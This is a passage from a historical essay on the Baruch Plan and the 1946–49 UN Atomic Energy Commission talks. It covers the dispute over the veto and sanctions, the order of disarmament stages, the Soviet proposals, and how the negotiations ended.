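Baruch's wording allowed private companies to go on owning uranium mines, and perhaps working them, under the Authority's rules, though he did not say they would. He never defined "dominion", and he left the pattern of control to depend on the geology and economics of each type of deposit. He wanted as little interference as possible with existing "private, corporate and state relationships".

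There was a practical case for this. Uranium often occurs in ore mined for other metals, and an Authority that took over every such mine would have been running a large metals business. Where uranium was a small part of the output, close supervision might have been enough.

The board had wanted the Authority to do all the mining so that any other uranium mine would be a breach. Baruch repeated this reasoning in his section on inspection, saying that dangerous work by anyone else would be "an unambiguous danger signal". If private firms could mine under licence, an unlicensed mine would still be a breach, but inspectors would also have to check whether the owners of licensed mines were declaring all their ore, which is the kind of auditing the board had hoped to avoid. How much this mattered would have depended on how many mines stayed in private hands. Baruch left that to later negotiation,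 though he did call tight control of raw materials "a keystone of the plan".

### The argument for punishment

Baruch's case for changing the voting rule runs as follows:

1. Nations will not trust a treaty that only outlaws the bomb, because earlier promises of this kind failed when nothing backed them up.
2. A treaty therefore has to deter cheating, and it will do so only if violators can expect quick and certain punishment.
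3. Under the United Nations Charter, the Security Council would have to order the punishment, and all five permanent members would have to agree.
4. A permanent member could therefore block its own punishment, or that of a country it wanted to protect.
5. So the veto must not apply to violations of the atomic treaty.

Baruch did not name the earlier failures, but the obvious example is the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, in which governments renounced war as an instrument of policy without creating any means of enforcement.

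Baruch listed five offences: illegally possessing or using an atomic bomb, illegally possessing or separating material suitable for one, seizing a plant that the Authority owned or licensed, wilfully interfering with the Authority's work, and running a dangerous project without its licence or against the licence's terms. These range from atomic war to obstructing an inspector, but he did not specify the penalty for any of them, which could be as serious "as the nations may wish". He left the negotiators to set the penalties, the hardest part of writing a penal code, but insisted in advance that nobody could veto a punishment.

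His one concrete suggestion was that the United Nations could hold individuals responsible, as the Allies were then doing with the surviving Nazi leaders at Nuremberg. This would have allowed a lighter response to a lesser offence. If an official hid a stock of ore, for example, the UN could prosecute that official. But the Allies could hold the Nuremberg trial because they had defeated and occupied Germany. A great power that had just broken the atomic treaty would hardly hand over the officials who had carried out its orders.

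Baruch also argued there would be too little time for debate. He thought another country might need several years to produce a bomb from scratch, but that once the Authority had built plants around the world, a country that seized one might have a bomb in twelve months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret. The board's estimate of a "year or more" was for building enough bombs to affect a war, and Baruch granted that presumably no nation would start a war with only one. His estimate was still the more cautious of the two, and the doubts about denaturing supported it.

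### Why the board relied on warning

The board left out sanctions deliberately. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu 1972), a Congressional Research Service study for the House Foreign Affairs Committee, recounts that Conant told the consultants at the start that sanctions were a matter for the Security Council. One consultant later said it would have been presumptuous for technical advisers to make recommendations on such a political subject.

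The group had nevertheless thought about what would follow a violation, and expected war. One member imagined the ruler of a fictional country, Ruritania, sending soldiers to throw out the Authority's staff and seize a plant. The ruler would need about a year to make a bomb. In the meantime, the other member countries would ask what had happened to their inspectors, get no satisfactory answer, and go to war with conventional weapons, using aircraft to bomb the atomic plant first.

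In this account, the Authority's only job is to give the warning. The board wrote that nations might respond "alone or in concert", and did not make their response depend on a Security Council vote. Its failure to discuss voting therefore left no gap in its reasoning, provided that governments would act on the warning.

Baruch doubted that this was enough. At a meeting before the speech, his advisers told the groups led by Acheson and Lilienthal that they had designed a warning device and not a secure system of control. Lilienthal agreed that it was only a warning device, but he and Acheson argued that absolute security was unattainable. Baruch estimated that it would give at most three months to a year of warning, and he wanted the American people to know how short that was. Both groups unanimously opposed sanctions, apparently because they thought sanctions were politically unworkable at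 the time.

Baruch kept pressing Byrnes and eventually won Truman's approval both for penalties and for removing the veto over them. Baruch also asked the military chiefs for their opinions, which were divided and played no part in the decision. General Dwight Eisenhower and Admiral Chester Nimitz doubted that sanctions would be effective or acceptable, while General Carl Spaatz supported them. When a reporter asked Truman on 20 June whether his endorsement of the plan covered its terms on the veto, he answered, "Including all the provisions which are in it", according to the transcript published by the Truman Library (1946).

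### Whether the voting rule could make a difference

Acheson's main objection was that punishing a great power means war, whatever the voting rule. Walter Lippmann, the newspaper columnist, and Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, made the same objection. If the Soviet Union had seized the Authority's plants on its territory, a Soviet veto could not have physically stopped the other powers from fighting, and a Security Council vote could not have made them fight if they were not ready to. Removing the veto on punishment would therefore have changed nothing, but asking for its removal gave the Soviet government a reason to reject the whole plan.

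The request also conflicted with the bargain on which the United Nations was founded. In the Charter negotiations, the United States had insisted on a veto, partly because the administration would not let anyone order American forces into action without its consent. Without a veto, the United States could in principle have been outvoted too, but in 1946 it could usually count on a majority, unlike the Soviet Union. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, said in July that abandoning unanimity among the permanent members would be "wrong, and perhaps fatal". Others also had doubts. According to Time's *Faces to the Sun*, Baruch's speech met with warm approval, but delegates then criticised the veto condition among themselves. On 27 June James Doyle, a State Department official, advised Acheson that the talks should keep to the functions of the Authority and that it was unwise to take up enforcement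 yet (Doyle, 1946).

According to an official history quoted by Wu, which draws on Baruch's discussions with his advisers, Baruch was quite aware that penalties would bring the United States into conflict with the veto, since war was the ultimate penalty. He wanted governments to commit to that penalty in advance, so that a country tempted to cheat would know what to expect. The American delegation added in a later memorandum that the veto would still apply to everything except atomic energy, where nations would give it up freely by signing the treaty.

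The reply is more convincing for smaller violators. A permanent member can use its veto to protect an ally, and American officials thought a violation was most likely to come from the Soviet Union or one of its allies. Against a small country, the Council can use measures short of war, such as cutting off trade. These depend on many governments taking part, and most will do so more readily if the Council has ordered it. The voting rule could therefore decide whether a small country was punished at all.

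Like Baruch, the Australian foreign minister, Herbert Evatt, wanted binding sanctions. While preparing his own statement to the UNAEC, he told his government in *Evatt to Department of External Affairs* that he would propose a convention whose parties each accepted "all of its obligations and sanctions".

Legitimacy mattered even against a great power. Article 51 of the Charter recognises a right of self-defence, alone or with others, "if an armed attack occurs". A government that has seized a plant and is still months away from a bomb has not attacked anyone. Under a strict reading, the other nations would have to wait, wasting the warning time that the board's design was meant to provide. If they attacked sooner, the violator could present itself as the victim. A Council decision that no one could veto would have given them legal authority to act during those months. I think this is the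 best argument for Baruch's position, because it does not assume that a vote can make an unwilling government fight.

The American memorandum also offered a way to get much of this authority without changing the veto. It suggested that the treaty might define "armed attack" to include certain steps towards an atomic attack. Other nations could then have treated such a step as grounds for self-defence, without a vote in the Council. The UNAEC included both ideas in the recommendations it adopted in December. According to a news report reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, the treaty would ban any veto that protected a wilful violator, and a grave violation might also give rise to the right of self-defence.

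If Baruch had relied on self-defence alone, he would not have had to ask the Soviet Union to give up its veto. His plan would have provided no way to order collective measures against a small country with a powerful protector, but it would have been little weaker against a great power. Each government would also have judged for itself whether a violation had occurred, which Moscow might have disliked as much as giving up the veto.

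A veto would do far more harm earlier, when the Authority decides whether to inspect a site or report a violation. If a permanent member could block those decisions, there might be no warning to act on. Ross's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that Acheson, a few days after talking to Baruch in late October, insisted on a clear distinction between enforcement and inspection. The American plan did leave administrative decisions to the Authority alone, but the public quarrel was about punishment.

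In 1947 the Soviet Union showed some flexibility on inspection, proposing that the control body adopt its own rules and decide by majority vote "in appropriate cases". Bernhard Bechhoefer, a historian of the negotiations whom Wu cites, thought the Americans could have explored what this phrase covered, and so moved the discussion from the veto to the less sensitive question of the control body's powers. Wu blames Baruch for refusing to do so, but Baruch had resigned that January, so his successors bear at least part of the responsibility for any missed opportunity. Bechhoefer also argued that the dispute over the veto let the Soviets oppose the plan "for the wrong reason", since they could defend the veto without explaining what inspection they would accept.

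### Baruch's motives

The best-supported explanation is that Baruch expected the Soviet Union to cheat and to use its veto to escape the consequences. Wu suggests this as a possibility, citing Washington's growing distrust of Moscow and the frequent Soviet vetoes in the Security Council's first months. It fits Baruch's argument, to colleagues and in public, that warning without punishment gave too little protection. But the evidence is circumstantial, because many American officials distrusted the Soviet Union and some of them, including Acheson, opposed his remedy.

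Others have stressed Baruch's wish to put his own mark on the plan. Before the speech, he had proposed widening the talks to cover the abolition of all weapons. Byrnes called this a serious mistake, and a member of the Senate's atomic energy committee told Baruch to "stick to his knitting". Joseph Lieberman's history *The Scorpion and the Tarantula* described the disarmament proposal as an expression of Baruch's "idealism and expansive self-image". Wu suggests that sanctions may have compensated Baruch for losing that proposal. The order of events is consistent with this, but his advisers John Hancock and Ferdinand Eberstadt also favoured the wider proposal, so vanity cannot be the whole explanation. Baruch also had a substantive reason for linking atomic control to general disarmament. He said in the speech that a country giving up its winning weapons would need a guarantee against other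 weapons and even against war itself.

The suspicion about mining comes from Baruch's investments. *American Prometheus*, Kai Bird and Martin Sherwin's biography of Oppenheimer, points out that Baruch had money in Newmont Mining, a company with uranium interests, and that his adviser Fred Searls was a senior figure there. This is good evidence of a conflict of interest but weaker evidence that Baruch acted on it, since a career financier might have opposed international ownership of mines on principle. The conflict also bears only on the mining clause, because punishing violators without a veto would not have benefited Newmont's shareholders.

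Propaganda is the least certain explanation. John Spanier and Joseph Nogee argued in *The Politics of Disarmament* (1962) that both sides in the postwar talks made attractive proposals containing a condition that the other was bound to refuse. The veto clause could have served that purpose, and Baruch did appeal over the heads of governments to "the peoples of the world". American officials certainly watched the effect on opinion. Doyle's memorandum passed on a view within the State Department that the Soviet Union had not "seized the moral leadership". But he wrote it almost two weeks after the speech and did not discuss why Baruch had wanted the clause. Baruch's reported arguments inside the government were about security, and he made them to colleagues who already accepted that the plan should go to the United Nations.

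## Which side gives up what first: the dispute over stages

Baruch and Gromyko argued in public mostly about punishment and the veto, but their governments disagreed just as deeply about the timing of the stages in which information, plants and finally bombs would pass to international control. In 1946 the United States had the bombs, the plants that made them and the know-how. The Soviet Union had uranium deposits of unknown size and an atomic programme that outsiders knew little about. Whichever government gave up its assets first would be worse off if the other then backed out.

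### Four American orders of steps

Vannevar Bush's plan of November 1945 had three stages, according to the Department of Energy. All nations would first open their research laboratories to foreign scientists. They would then exchange practical information, such as industrial methods, and set up an inspection system. Finally, they would agree to use atomic energy only for peaceful purposes. Zaidi and Dafoe add that the second-stage exchange would start with raw materials and facilities and finish with the most secret know-how, and that the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses at the end. Until then it could withdraw and keep its weapons and plants, but it could not take back the know-how it had shared, so Bush was asking his government to take a risk before the last stage.

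A State Department committee under Benjamin Cohen and Leo Pasvolsky revised this plan for Byrnes to take to Moscow in December. It kept the stages but allowed a later one to begin before an earlier one was complete. This might have saved time by letting inspectors start work while some laboratories were still closed. It also weakened a safeguard, since under a strict sequence a government can refuse the next step until the others have finished the last one. The General Assembly's resolution of January 1946 instead required the UNAEC to work by separate stages and complete each successfully before starting the next.

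The Acheson–Lilienthal report left most of the schedule to negotiators. Barnard and colleagues wrote that the order and timing of the steps might decide whether nations accepted the plan, but would not affect whether it worked. The only fixed step was control of uranium and thorium, which had to come first because everything else depended on it. Early on, the Authority could also begin research, allow the use of tracers and small reactors, and keep interim accounts of the American plants' output. The charter would set the dates for transferring plants, stockpiles and bombs, and might require the Authority to certify that it controlled raw materials before it took on certain other work.

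The board expected the United States to release its secrets in stages. The UNAEC would need some theoretical and descriptive information, but almost no know-how, to discuss the plan. The Authority would need more once it existed, but would get practical details only for the work it was about to start. If the charter postponed research on explosives, the United States could keep bomb design secret until that research began. The board could not say whether the early disclosures would save a rival a year or so, or no significant time.

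The United States would therefore risk little at the beginning, although by the end it would have given up nearly all of its atomic advantage. The board told its American readers that if the plan broke down at any time during the transition, the United States would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons", because at least the existing plants would still be on its soil.

Baruch kept this order but set stricter conditions for the last steps. In his June speech he said the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones once an adequate control system was working and punishments for violators were in place. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the result as a "hidden U.S. veto". The plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States gave up little in the early stages and could stop partway through without losing much. The description is fair,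 but it fits the report almost as well, since the board had also put raw materials first and pointed out the American advantage. Baruch added the condition about punishment, the subject on which the two governments were least likely to agree.

### The Gromyko Plan

Gromyko replied on 19 June with two papers that reversed the order. Gromyko (1946), in *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons*, proposed a treaty banning atomic weapons. Under its terms, as Zaidi and Dafoe summarise them:

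- the parties would agree not to make or use atomic weapons;
- they would destroy all existing atomic weapons within three months of the treaty coming into force;
- a violation would be a "crime against humanity", with penalties set by each country's own laws.

His companion paper, *Proposal concerning the organization of the work of the Commission* (1946), called for two committees under the Security Council, one to organise the exchange of atomic information and the other to see that states kept the agreement. The veto would apply to all atomic matters. According to the Department of Energy, measures to ensure compliance would be considered only after the ban was in force.

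Gromyko argued that the secret of producing atomic energy could not last indefinitely, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*. Lilienthal's board had said much the same about the American monopoly. Under Gromyko's proposal, each nation would keep its own mines, reactors and separation plants and promise not to use them for weapons. The proposal included neither the control of raw materials that the board had proposed nor international management of plants. The board had unanimously rejected an agreement of this kind in March, and Gromyko's provided for even less inspection.

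In July Gromyko told a private committee meeting that critics were wrong to think Moscow wanted only national action against violators, since the Security Council could take international action and impose sanctions if necessary. But any permanent member could veto those sanctions. He also told the meeting that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, and that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*.

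The lack of inspection would have hurt the Soviet Union too. Without inspectors, Moscow could not have checked that the United States had destroyed all its bombs, and a few hidden ones would have mattered a great deal if nobody else had any.

The table compares the five orders of steps.

| Plan | Information | Inspection | Plants | Bombs | Who could still withdraw cheaply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
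| Bush, November 1945 | Basic science first, then practical know-how | Begins in the second stage | Stay national, under inspection | Converted to peaceful uses last | The United States, though it would have lost its secrets by the end of the second stage |
| Cohen–Pasvolsky, December 1945 | As in Bush's plan, but stages may overlap | As in Bush's plan, but may begin earlier | As in Bush's plan | As in Bush's plan | The United States, but with less right to wait for others to finish a stage |
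| The report, March 1946 | In batches, as the UNAEC and then the Authority need it | Begins with a survey of raw materials | Pass to the Authority on a negotiated schedule | Given up on a negotiated date | The United States, until its plants and bombs are gone or other countries have similar plants |
| Baruch, June 1946 | Much as in the report | Begins with a survey of raw materials | Pass to the Authority's management by stages | Given up once control and punishment are working | The United States, until control is working |
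| Gromyko, June 1946 | Exchanged through a committee | Considered after the ban is in force | Stay national | Destroyed within three months | The Soviet Union, once the American bombs are gone |

### Why each side rejected the other's order

The Gromyko Plan would have required the United States to destroy its most powerful weapons in exchange for a promise. According to the Department of Energy, American officials would not surrender the bomb without adequate controls because they believed that Soviet troops threatened Europe, where the United States was rapidly withdrawing its own forces. The United States would have kept its plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford and could have used them to replace the bombs. But it would first have had to learn that the Soviet Union was cheating, and the plan gave it no inspectors to find out.

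Henry Wallace, the American Secretary of Commerce, gave the best-known statement of the Soviet difficulty in a letter to Truman on 23 July 1946. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play in the negotiations: American ignorance of its progress in atomic research and of its uranium and thorium. In his view, the United States was asking to see both cards immediately, while it kept its bombs, plants and bombers and would decide afterwards whether to go on with the game. Wallace wanted a treaty that laid down a definite sequence of events. His department published the letter in September. According to *Wallace Again*, a press report from that month, he assumed that the United States had much the stronger bargaining position.

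Wallace overstated the legal freedom that the American plan gave Washington, but he was right about its practical effect. The board had expected the charter to fix the sequence, so a government that stopped halfway would have been breaking a treaty. The survey would also have covered every member's uranium, including America's. But the United States already had bombs, so it had less to lose by disclosing its ore supplies. If it had broken the treaty halfway through, it would still have been the only country with atomic weapons, and other countries could have done little about it.

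The board was too quick to separate the question of whether the plan would work from whether nations would accept it. It presented controlling raw materials first as a technical requirement and left the order of the other steps to diplomacy. But this first step required the most from the Soviet Union at the start, so the one part of the sequence that the board fixed made the diplomats' task much harder.

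### An illustrative calculation

The following case is invented, and its numbers do not measure anything from 1946. Suppose a state that moves first loses an amount *c* if the other side then withdraws, and gains *g* if both complete the deal. Staying out is worth zero. If *p* is the chance that the deal is completed, the state should join only if its expected gain is greater than its expected loss:

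*p* × *g* > (1 − *p*) × *c*, which means *p* > *c* / (*c* + *g*).

When *c* is 3 and *g* is 2, the state should join only if it thinks the chance of completion is above 3/5, or 60 per cent.

Under the American order, the Soviet Union moves first. It discloses its uranium and its plants, and to join it needs to be more than 60 per cent confident that the United States will eventually give up the bomb. The United States can wait until it has seen the Soviet Union do its part, so it risks little and can join with much less confidence. If the order is reversed, as Gromyko proposed, the United States destroys its bombs first and needs that same confidence in the Soviet Union, which can now wait.

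In this example, a state that sees no better than an even chance of completion will refuse to go first, even though it would gain from the finished deal. So two governments that both want an agreement can still reject each other's proposals. The chance needed to justify going first rises with the possible loss. It would have to exceed 33 per cent if *c* were 1, and 75 per cent if *c* were 6.

The assumption that staying out is worth zero matters most for the Soviet Union. The gain *g* is the value of the deal compared with having no deal, and Stalin's government, which was already building its own bomb, might have valued the deal very little. If *g* is negative, a state would refuse under any order of steps, even if it were certain that the other side would keep its word.

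### When inspectors can also find targets

So far the calculation treats the loss from going first as a fixed number. For the Soviet Union, much of that loss would have come from the inspection itself. Inspection thorough enough to reassure one side may expose the other to attack, a problem political scientists call the transparency–security trade-off. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) analyses it with a model in which one state might secretly arm and another wants to make sure it does not.

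In the model, a deal with inspectors requires the inspected state to be open enough that the other state can detect cheating reliably and so deter it. The inspected state must also stay closed enough that the inspecting state would rather keep the deal than use what it has learned to attack or to win an arms race. If deterring cheating requires more openness than the inspected state can safely allow, no deal is possible. This can happen even when both states would be better off with an agreement, because the inspecting state cannot convincingly promise to ignore useful military information.

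Coe and Vaynman find that without the trade-off, the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. The inspected state could allow more inspection until the other was sure to notice any cheating. The inspecting state would then be no worse off militarily than without a deal, and both would save the cost of arming. In the model, the inspecting state also rewards compliance with a better settlement of their other disputes. The American plan offered the Soviet Union a share in atomic energy, but no comparable settlement of their political disputes.

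Their example of this trade-off is Iraq in the 1990s. Saddam Hussein's government obstructed inspections even though it had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, because it feared that the United States would use the access to help overthrow it. The obstruction convinced other governments that it was still hiding weapons.

Coe and Vaynman say the trade-off affected superpower negotiations from the beginning of the Cold War. The Cold War cases they examine in detail are later, such as the talks that led to the SALT I agreements and the INF Treaty on missiles, so applying the model to 1946 takes some inference, but the conditions fit well. The trade-off is worse for a closed state whose government controls the press and runs the relevant plants through its military or security services. Lavrenti Beria, Stalin's long-serving secret police chief, oversaw the Soviet atomic project.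 Visitors to its mines and factories could have learned about railways, power supplies and other industry, and the country receiving their reports would have had atomic bombs and long-range bombers. A Belfer Center summary of a seminar by Vaynman says more generally that monitoring can reveal "other capabilities or targets".

There is less direct evidence of what Soviet leaders feared. In the statements reported in June and July, Gromyko did not say that inspectors would help American bombers find targets, though a government that feared this would have had good reason not to say so. In October 1946, the Soviet diplomat A. A. Sobolev told Baruch's aide Franklin Lindsay that the Soviet Union wanted to pursue its own policies "without any interference or control from the outside". His remark is consistent with a fear of attack, but also with a wish to build the bomb undisturbed or to keep foreigners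 out for political reasons.

The trade-off gives a reason why each side wanted the other to go first. Inspection would have been less dangerous for the Soviet Union once the United States had no atomic bombs with which to attack the places inspectors found. Destroying the bombs would have reduced that danger but not removed it, since the United States would still have had its bombers and the ability to make more bombs. The United States, in turn, would have risked less by disarming if inspectors were already inside the Soviet Union.

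International ownership might have eased the problem in one respect. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissionable material with a ban on turning it into weapons. Production needs a few large, slow plants that are hard to disguise, whereas weapons work could take place at many military bases. The Acheson–Lilienthal plan concentrated on production, and the Authority could have built its plants well away from Soviet military sites. The uranium survey would have been much more intrusive, and the United States proposed to begin with it.

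### Whether smaller, matched steps could have helped

Both governments proposed orders in which one side gave up something large before the other did. They could instead have divided the concessions into smaller ones and exchanged them in turn. In the invented case above, suppose the first mover splits its possible loss of 3 into three equal parts and the other side matches each part before the next. If a matched exchange leaves neither side worse off, the first mover never loses more than 1 in a breakdown and still gains 2 if the deal is completed. It should then join if the chance of completing all three rounds is above 1/(1 + 2), or about 33 per cent, rather than the earlier 60 per cent.

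American officials had considered limited steps in 1945, including a matched halt to bomb work, which Stimson proposed that September in his *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945). Robert Patterson, who succeeded him that month, supported the idea in *Proposed Action for Control of Atomic Bombs*, written after the Cabinet discussion of 21 September. Under the halt, the United States would have lost little that it could not recover, because it would have kept its plants and experts. Its rivals could have seen large American plants close, but Americans would have found it harder to confirm a halt inside the Soviet Union. Washington would eventually have wanted inspectors, which would have brought back the trade-off.

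Bush and Groves made a more modest and tentative suggestion in their November memorandum to Byrnes. During negotiations, the United States could keep producing the explosive material but announce that it would store it in bars instead of assembling it into bombs. Once a workable international inspection system existed, the United States would invite inspectors to see the bars. They thought this would be partial proof of good will, because the material could not be used in a surprise attack without a period of preparation. The only drawback they saw was that delay.

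This would have been a good opening move, but Truman never made the announcement. The United States could have made the move alone, and reversed it if the Soviet Union gave nothing in return. The United States would also have been offering to open its own stores to inspectors, whereas the later plans asked the Soviet Union to reveal its secrets early. But the memorandum did not propose dismantling the bombs already built, and until inspectors arrived, the Soviet Union would have had only an American statement to rely on.

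Lindsay doubted that such a gesture would have worked. After talking with Sobolev, he concluded that a halt to making bombs would "in no way induce the Russians" to let inspectors in. His view deserves some weight because it came from a private conversation with a Soviet official, and the Department of Energy notes that few such exchanges are on record. But this was a single conversation, four months after Baruch's speech, when both sides had already taken firm public positions, so it is weaker evidence of how Moscow would have responded to an offer in the autumn of 1945.

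Some of the concessions were also hard to divide. A government can reveal its uranium deposits region by region, but it cannot hide a secret plant's location again once inspectors have seen it. Giving up the last few bombs is a larger step than giving up the same number from a big stockpile. Coe and Vaynman explain that a limit of a hundred weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons change the balance of power much more when nobody is supposed to have any. In 1946 the United States had only a handful of bombs, so it could not make many small reductions before giving up the last few.

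Small steps are easiest when each side can check them from outside the other's territory. Between the world wars, the great powers' most successful arms agreements limited the building of large warships, which governments could monitor through ordinary spying. The nearest equivalent in 1946 was atomic testing. The United States exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific that July, in front of foreign observers, and the world would have noticed a cancellation. The Soviet Union had no bomb to test until 1949, so it could not have offered a matching step that Americans could see.

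## How the negotiations ended and what was built instead

Less than three weeks after Baruch's speech, the United States exploded an atomic bomb above a fleet of unmanned warships at Bikini. It set off another underwater on 25 July. According to the National Security Archive's *Operation Crossroads 70 Years Later* (2016), the tests grew out of a quarrel between the Navy and air force leaders, who thought that atomic bombs had made navies obsolete. The Navy wanted to find out how its ships would fare. In March 1946 the Navy had moved 167 islanders off the atoll. They believed they would soon return, but later tests left Bikini virtually uninhabitable.

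Truman had postponed the first test from 15 May to 1 July because it conflicted with the UN discussions. But the UNAEC did not meet until 14 June, so the delay made the conflict worse by moving the test from before the talks to the middle of them.

The State Department invited every UNAEC member to send observers to the tests, as Acheson (1946) told American diplomats that May in *Circular telegram*. One of the two Soviet observers, Simon Alexandrov, was in charge of uranium for the Soviet bomb project. He told an American scientist that the purpose of the tests was "to frighten the Soviets", and that they were not afraid. Conant argued that the Russians were more likely to accept effective control if the United States went on making bombs. There is little evidence that the tests changed either side's position. Gromyko had put forward his plan before the first explosion, though the tests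 had been public knowledge for months.

### What the scientists could agree on

A subcommittee chaired by Evatt met five times between 1 and 11 July to look for common ground. It took no votes. The UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946) lists the three questions on which Evatt found the members divided:

- whether to negotiate a ban on atomic weapons by itself, or to make the ban part of a general system of control;
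- what kinds of control the system would need;
- how the controls would be related to the United Nations.

On 31 July the delegates turned to an easier question, asking a committee of scientists, one from each of the twelve member countries, whether effective control was possible at all. The scientists met almost daily in August and adopted their report unanimously on 26 September. They found no basis in the available facts for "supposing that effective control is not technologically feasible".

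The scientists knew of no technical obstacle to control, but they had not shown that any particular system would work, and they recommended none. They declined to say whether control was politically feasible. The Soviet member voted for the report with a reservation, calling most of its conclusions "hypothetical and conditional" because the committee's information was limited and incomplete. The scientists had acknowledged those limits in the report, and the United States was still keeping much of the relevant information secret.

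In October the delegates agreed, again unanimously, to examine what safeguards each stage of atomic energy production needed, from the uranium mine to the power reactor. They met informally about twice a week and finished a draft on 13 December, but they had put off Evatt's three questions.

### Molotov's speech and the December vote

Molotov attacked the Baruch Plan on 29 October, at the UN General Assembly's *Forty-second Plenary Meeting* (1946). He called it selfish and said it aimed to preserve an American monopoly that could not last. He warned that a country using atomic bombs might find others using them too. Two days earlier, Molotov had told Stalin in *Cable Nos. 97-98* (1946) that the speech would deal mainly with the veto, the atomic bomb and arms reduction, and a handwritten note on the cable records Stalin's agreement.

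During the Assembly's debates he also conceded that the veto should not apply to the day-to-day work of a control body, according to Kihss's (1946) New York Herald Tribune report, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*.

In November the UNAEC decided to report to the Security Council by 31 December, when several of its members would change. Baruch presented his proposed findings on 5 December. Gromyko said on 17 December that he needed more time to study them. The UNAEC approved the principles of the findings on 20 December, and the Soviet delegation took no part in the drafting that followed.

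On 30 December Gromyko asked the UNAEC to set the draft report aside and consider the American proposals item by item. That evening the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), cabled home his main objections: the report did not place the control system under the Security Council, its veto clauses amounted to revising the Charter, and it did not make a ban on atomic weapons the first step. The Australians complained that he wanted to return to the position at the end of June. His points were very close to the questions Evatt had identified in July.

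Gromyko repeated Molotov's concession, offering majority decisions "in appropriate cases". Wu blamed Baruch for not exploring this offer. Baruch was still the American delegate when Gromyko made it, so her criticism is stronger than it would be if the offer came in 1947, the date usually given.

The Dutch delegate suggested a separate vote on the veto clauses, to show how much else the members agreed on, but he did not press it. A separate vote would have been a useful test of the Soviet position, although Gromyko's other objections make it doubtful that he would have voted for the rest. Baruch moved that the UNAEC adopt the whole report. Ten members voted in favour: Australia, Brazil, Britain, Canada, China, Egypt, France, Mexico, the Netherlands and the United States. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained.

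### Which body voted, and when the veto came

The records show that this vote took place in the UNAEC and that nobody voted against. Several later accounts wrongly place it in the Security Council or call it a Soviet veto. It cannot have been a Council vote, because twelve states took part and the Council had only eleven members. The UNAEC's rules required only a simple majority, so the Soviet Union had no veto there.

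Ten votes in the UN Atomic Energy Commission were enough to adopt a report but not to commit the Soviet Union to a treaty. The ten members who cast them had not settled the details of a treaty among themselves either. The Commission said it still had to study the control agency's detailed powers, staff and finances, and the transition to full control.

The Security Council was still discussing the report on 14 February 1947 (UN Security Council, *Hundred and Sixth Meeting*). On 10 March it unanimously adopted resolution 20, which asked the UNAEC to continue its work and write a second report. The Soviet Union could vote for the resolution because it described any agreement on parts of the first report as preliminary.

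The Soviet Union formally vetoed an American resolution on the majority's plan more than a year later, on 22 June 1948, after the UNAEC had produced three reports. The UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-Fifth Meeting* (1948) gives the text of the resolution, which would have approved the plan as "the necessary basis" for effective control. Nine members voted for it. The Soviet Union and Ukraine, which had its own UN seat, voted against it, and the Soviet vote defeated it.

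Canada then proposed simply sending the reports to the General Assembly. Gromyko argued that this too was a matter of substance, which he could have vetoed, but he abstained. The Council adopted the Canadian resolution by nine votes to none, with two abstentions.

### The Soviet inspection proposals of June 1947

On 11 June 1947, between resolution 20 and the veto, Gromyko presented the Soviet Union's most detailed offer on inspection. An index to the records of the UN Atomic Energy Commission lists it alongside the American and majority schemes. The controlling body was called the Atomic Development Authority in the American scheme, the international control agency in the majority's and the international control commission in the Soviet one.

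Under the Soviet scheme, nations would keep their mines and plants. International inspectors would visit them periodically, check the accounts and measure the material. They could carry out special investigations if they suspected a country was breaking the ban on atomic weapons. The control commission could make recommendations to governments and to the Security Council, where the veto would still apply, but it could not punish anyone itself.

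The Soviet Union was now offering to admit foreign inspectors regularly to its mines and plants. This went well beyond the Gromyko Plan of 1946, under which compliance measures would have waited until a ban on the bomb was in force. But the regular visits would cover only the plants that a government had declared. Inspectors could look for a secret plant only if they already had grounds for suspicion, and Lilienthal's board had warned that an agency that only inspected would know too little to find one. The Soviet Union also still wanted a separate treaty banning the bomb, and expected it to come first.

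A majority of the UNAEC rejected the proposals in April 1948. In May the commission's third report declared a deadlock and recommended suspending the negotiations until the General Assembly or the UNAEC's permanent members found a basis for agreement.

At the Security Council in June, the Ukrainian delegate, Dmitry Manuilsky, accused the United States of trying to replace control over men's actions with "control over things". He imagined Chicago deciding to stop the slaughter of cattle. The simplest method, he said, would be to ban it and enforce the ban, but the butchers would first demand control of the ore used to make their knives and only then discuss the ban.

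The comparison leaves out the problem of dual use. A slaughterhouse would have no lawful use after the ban, so inspectors would know that any still running was breaking it. But a plutonium reactor and the material it made could both have lawful uses. The Colombian delegate replied that he did not see how anyone could check that countries had destroyed their bombs without a control body in place.

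### The Soviet bomb and the end of the UNAEC

The American resolution of June 1948 would also have approved the recommendation to suspend negotiations. The Soviet Union vetoed it, which left the UNAEC formally in charge of the subject, as the Council's president pointed out. In November the General Assembly expressed deep concern at the deadlock and asked the UNAEC to resume work. The members met again in 1949, made no progress, and stopped in July.

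On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a plutonium bomb in Kazakhstan. Its design closely followed the American bomb dropped on Nagasaki, which Soviet spies at Los Alamos had described. Moscow did not announce the test, but an American aircraft collected radioactive debris over the North Pacific a few days later, and Truman told the public on 23 September. The United States had detected the explosion without inspectors on Soviet soil, although it had not known how close the Soviet programme was to a bomb.

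From then on, an agreement would have had to disarm two countries. Private talks among the permanent members of the UNAEC ended in January 1950, when the Soviet delegate walked out over who should represent China. The General Assembly dissolved the UNAEC on 11 January 1952 and gave its work to a new Disarmament Commission, which also dealt with conventional weapons. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) dates the dissolution to 1949, but that is when the UNAEC stopped meeting.

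### Atoms for Peace and the IAEA

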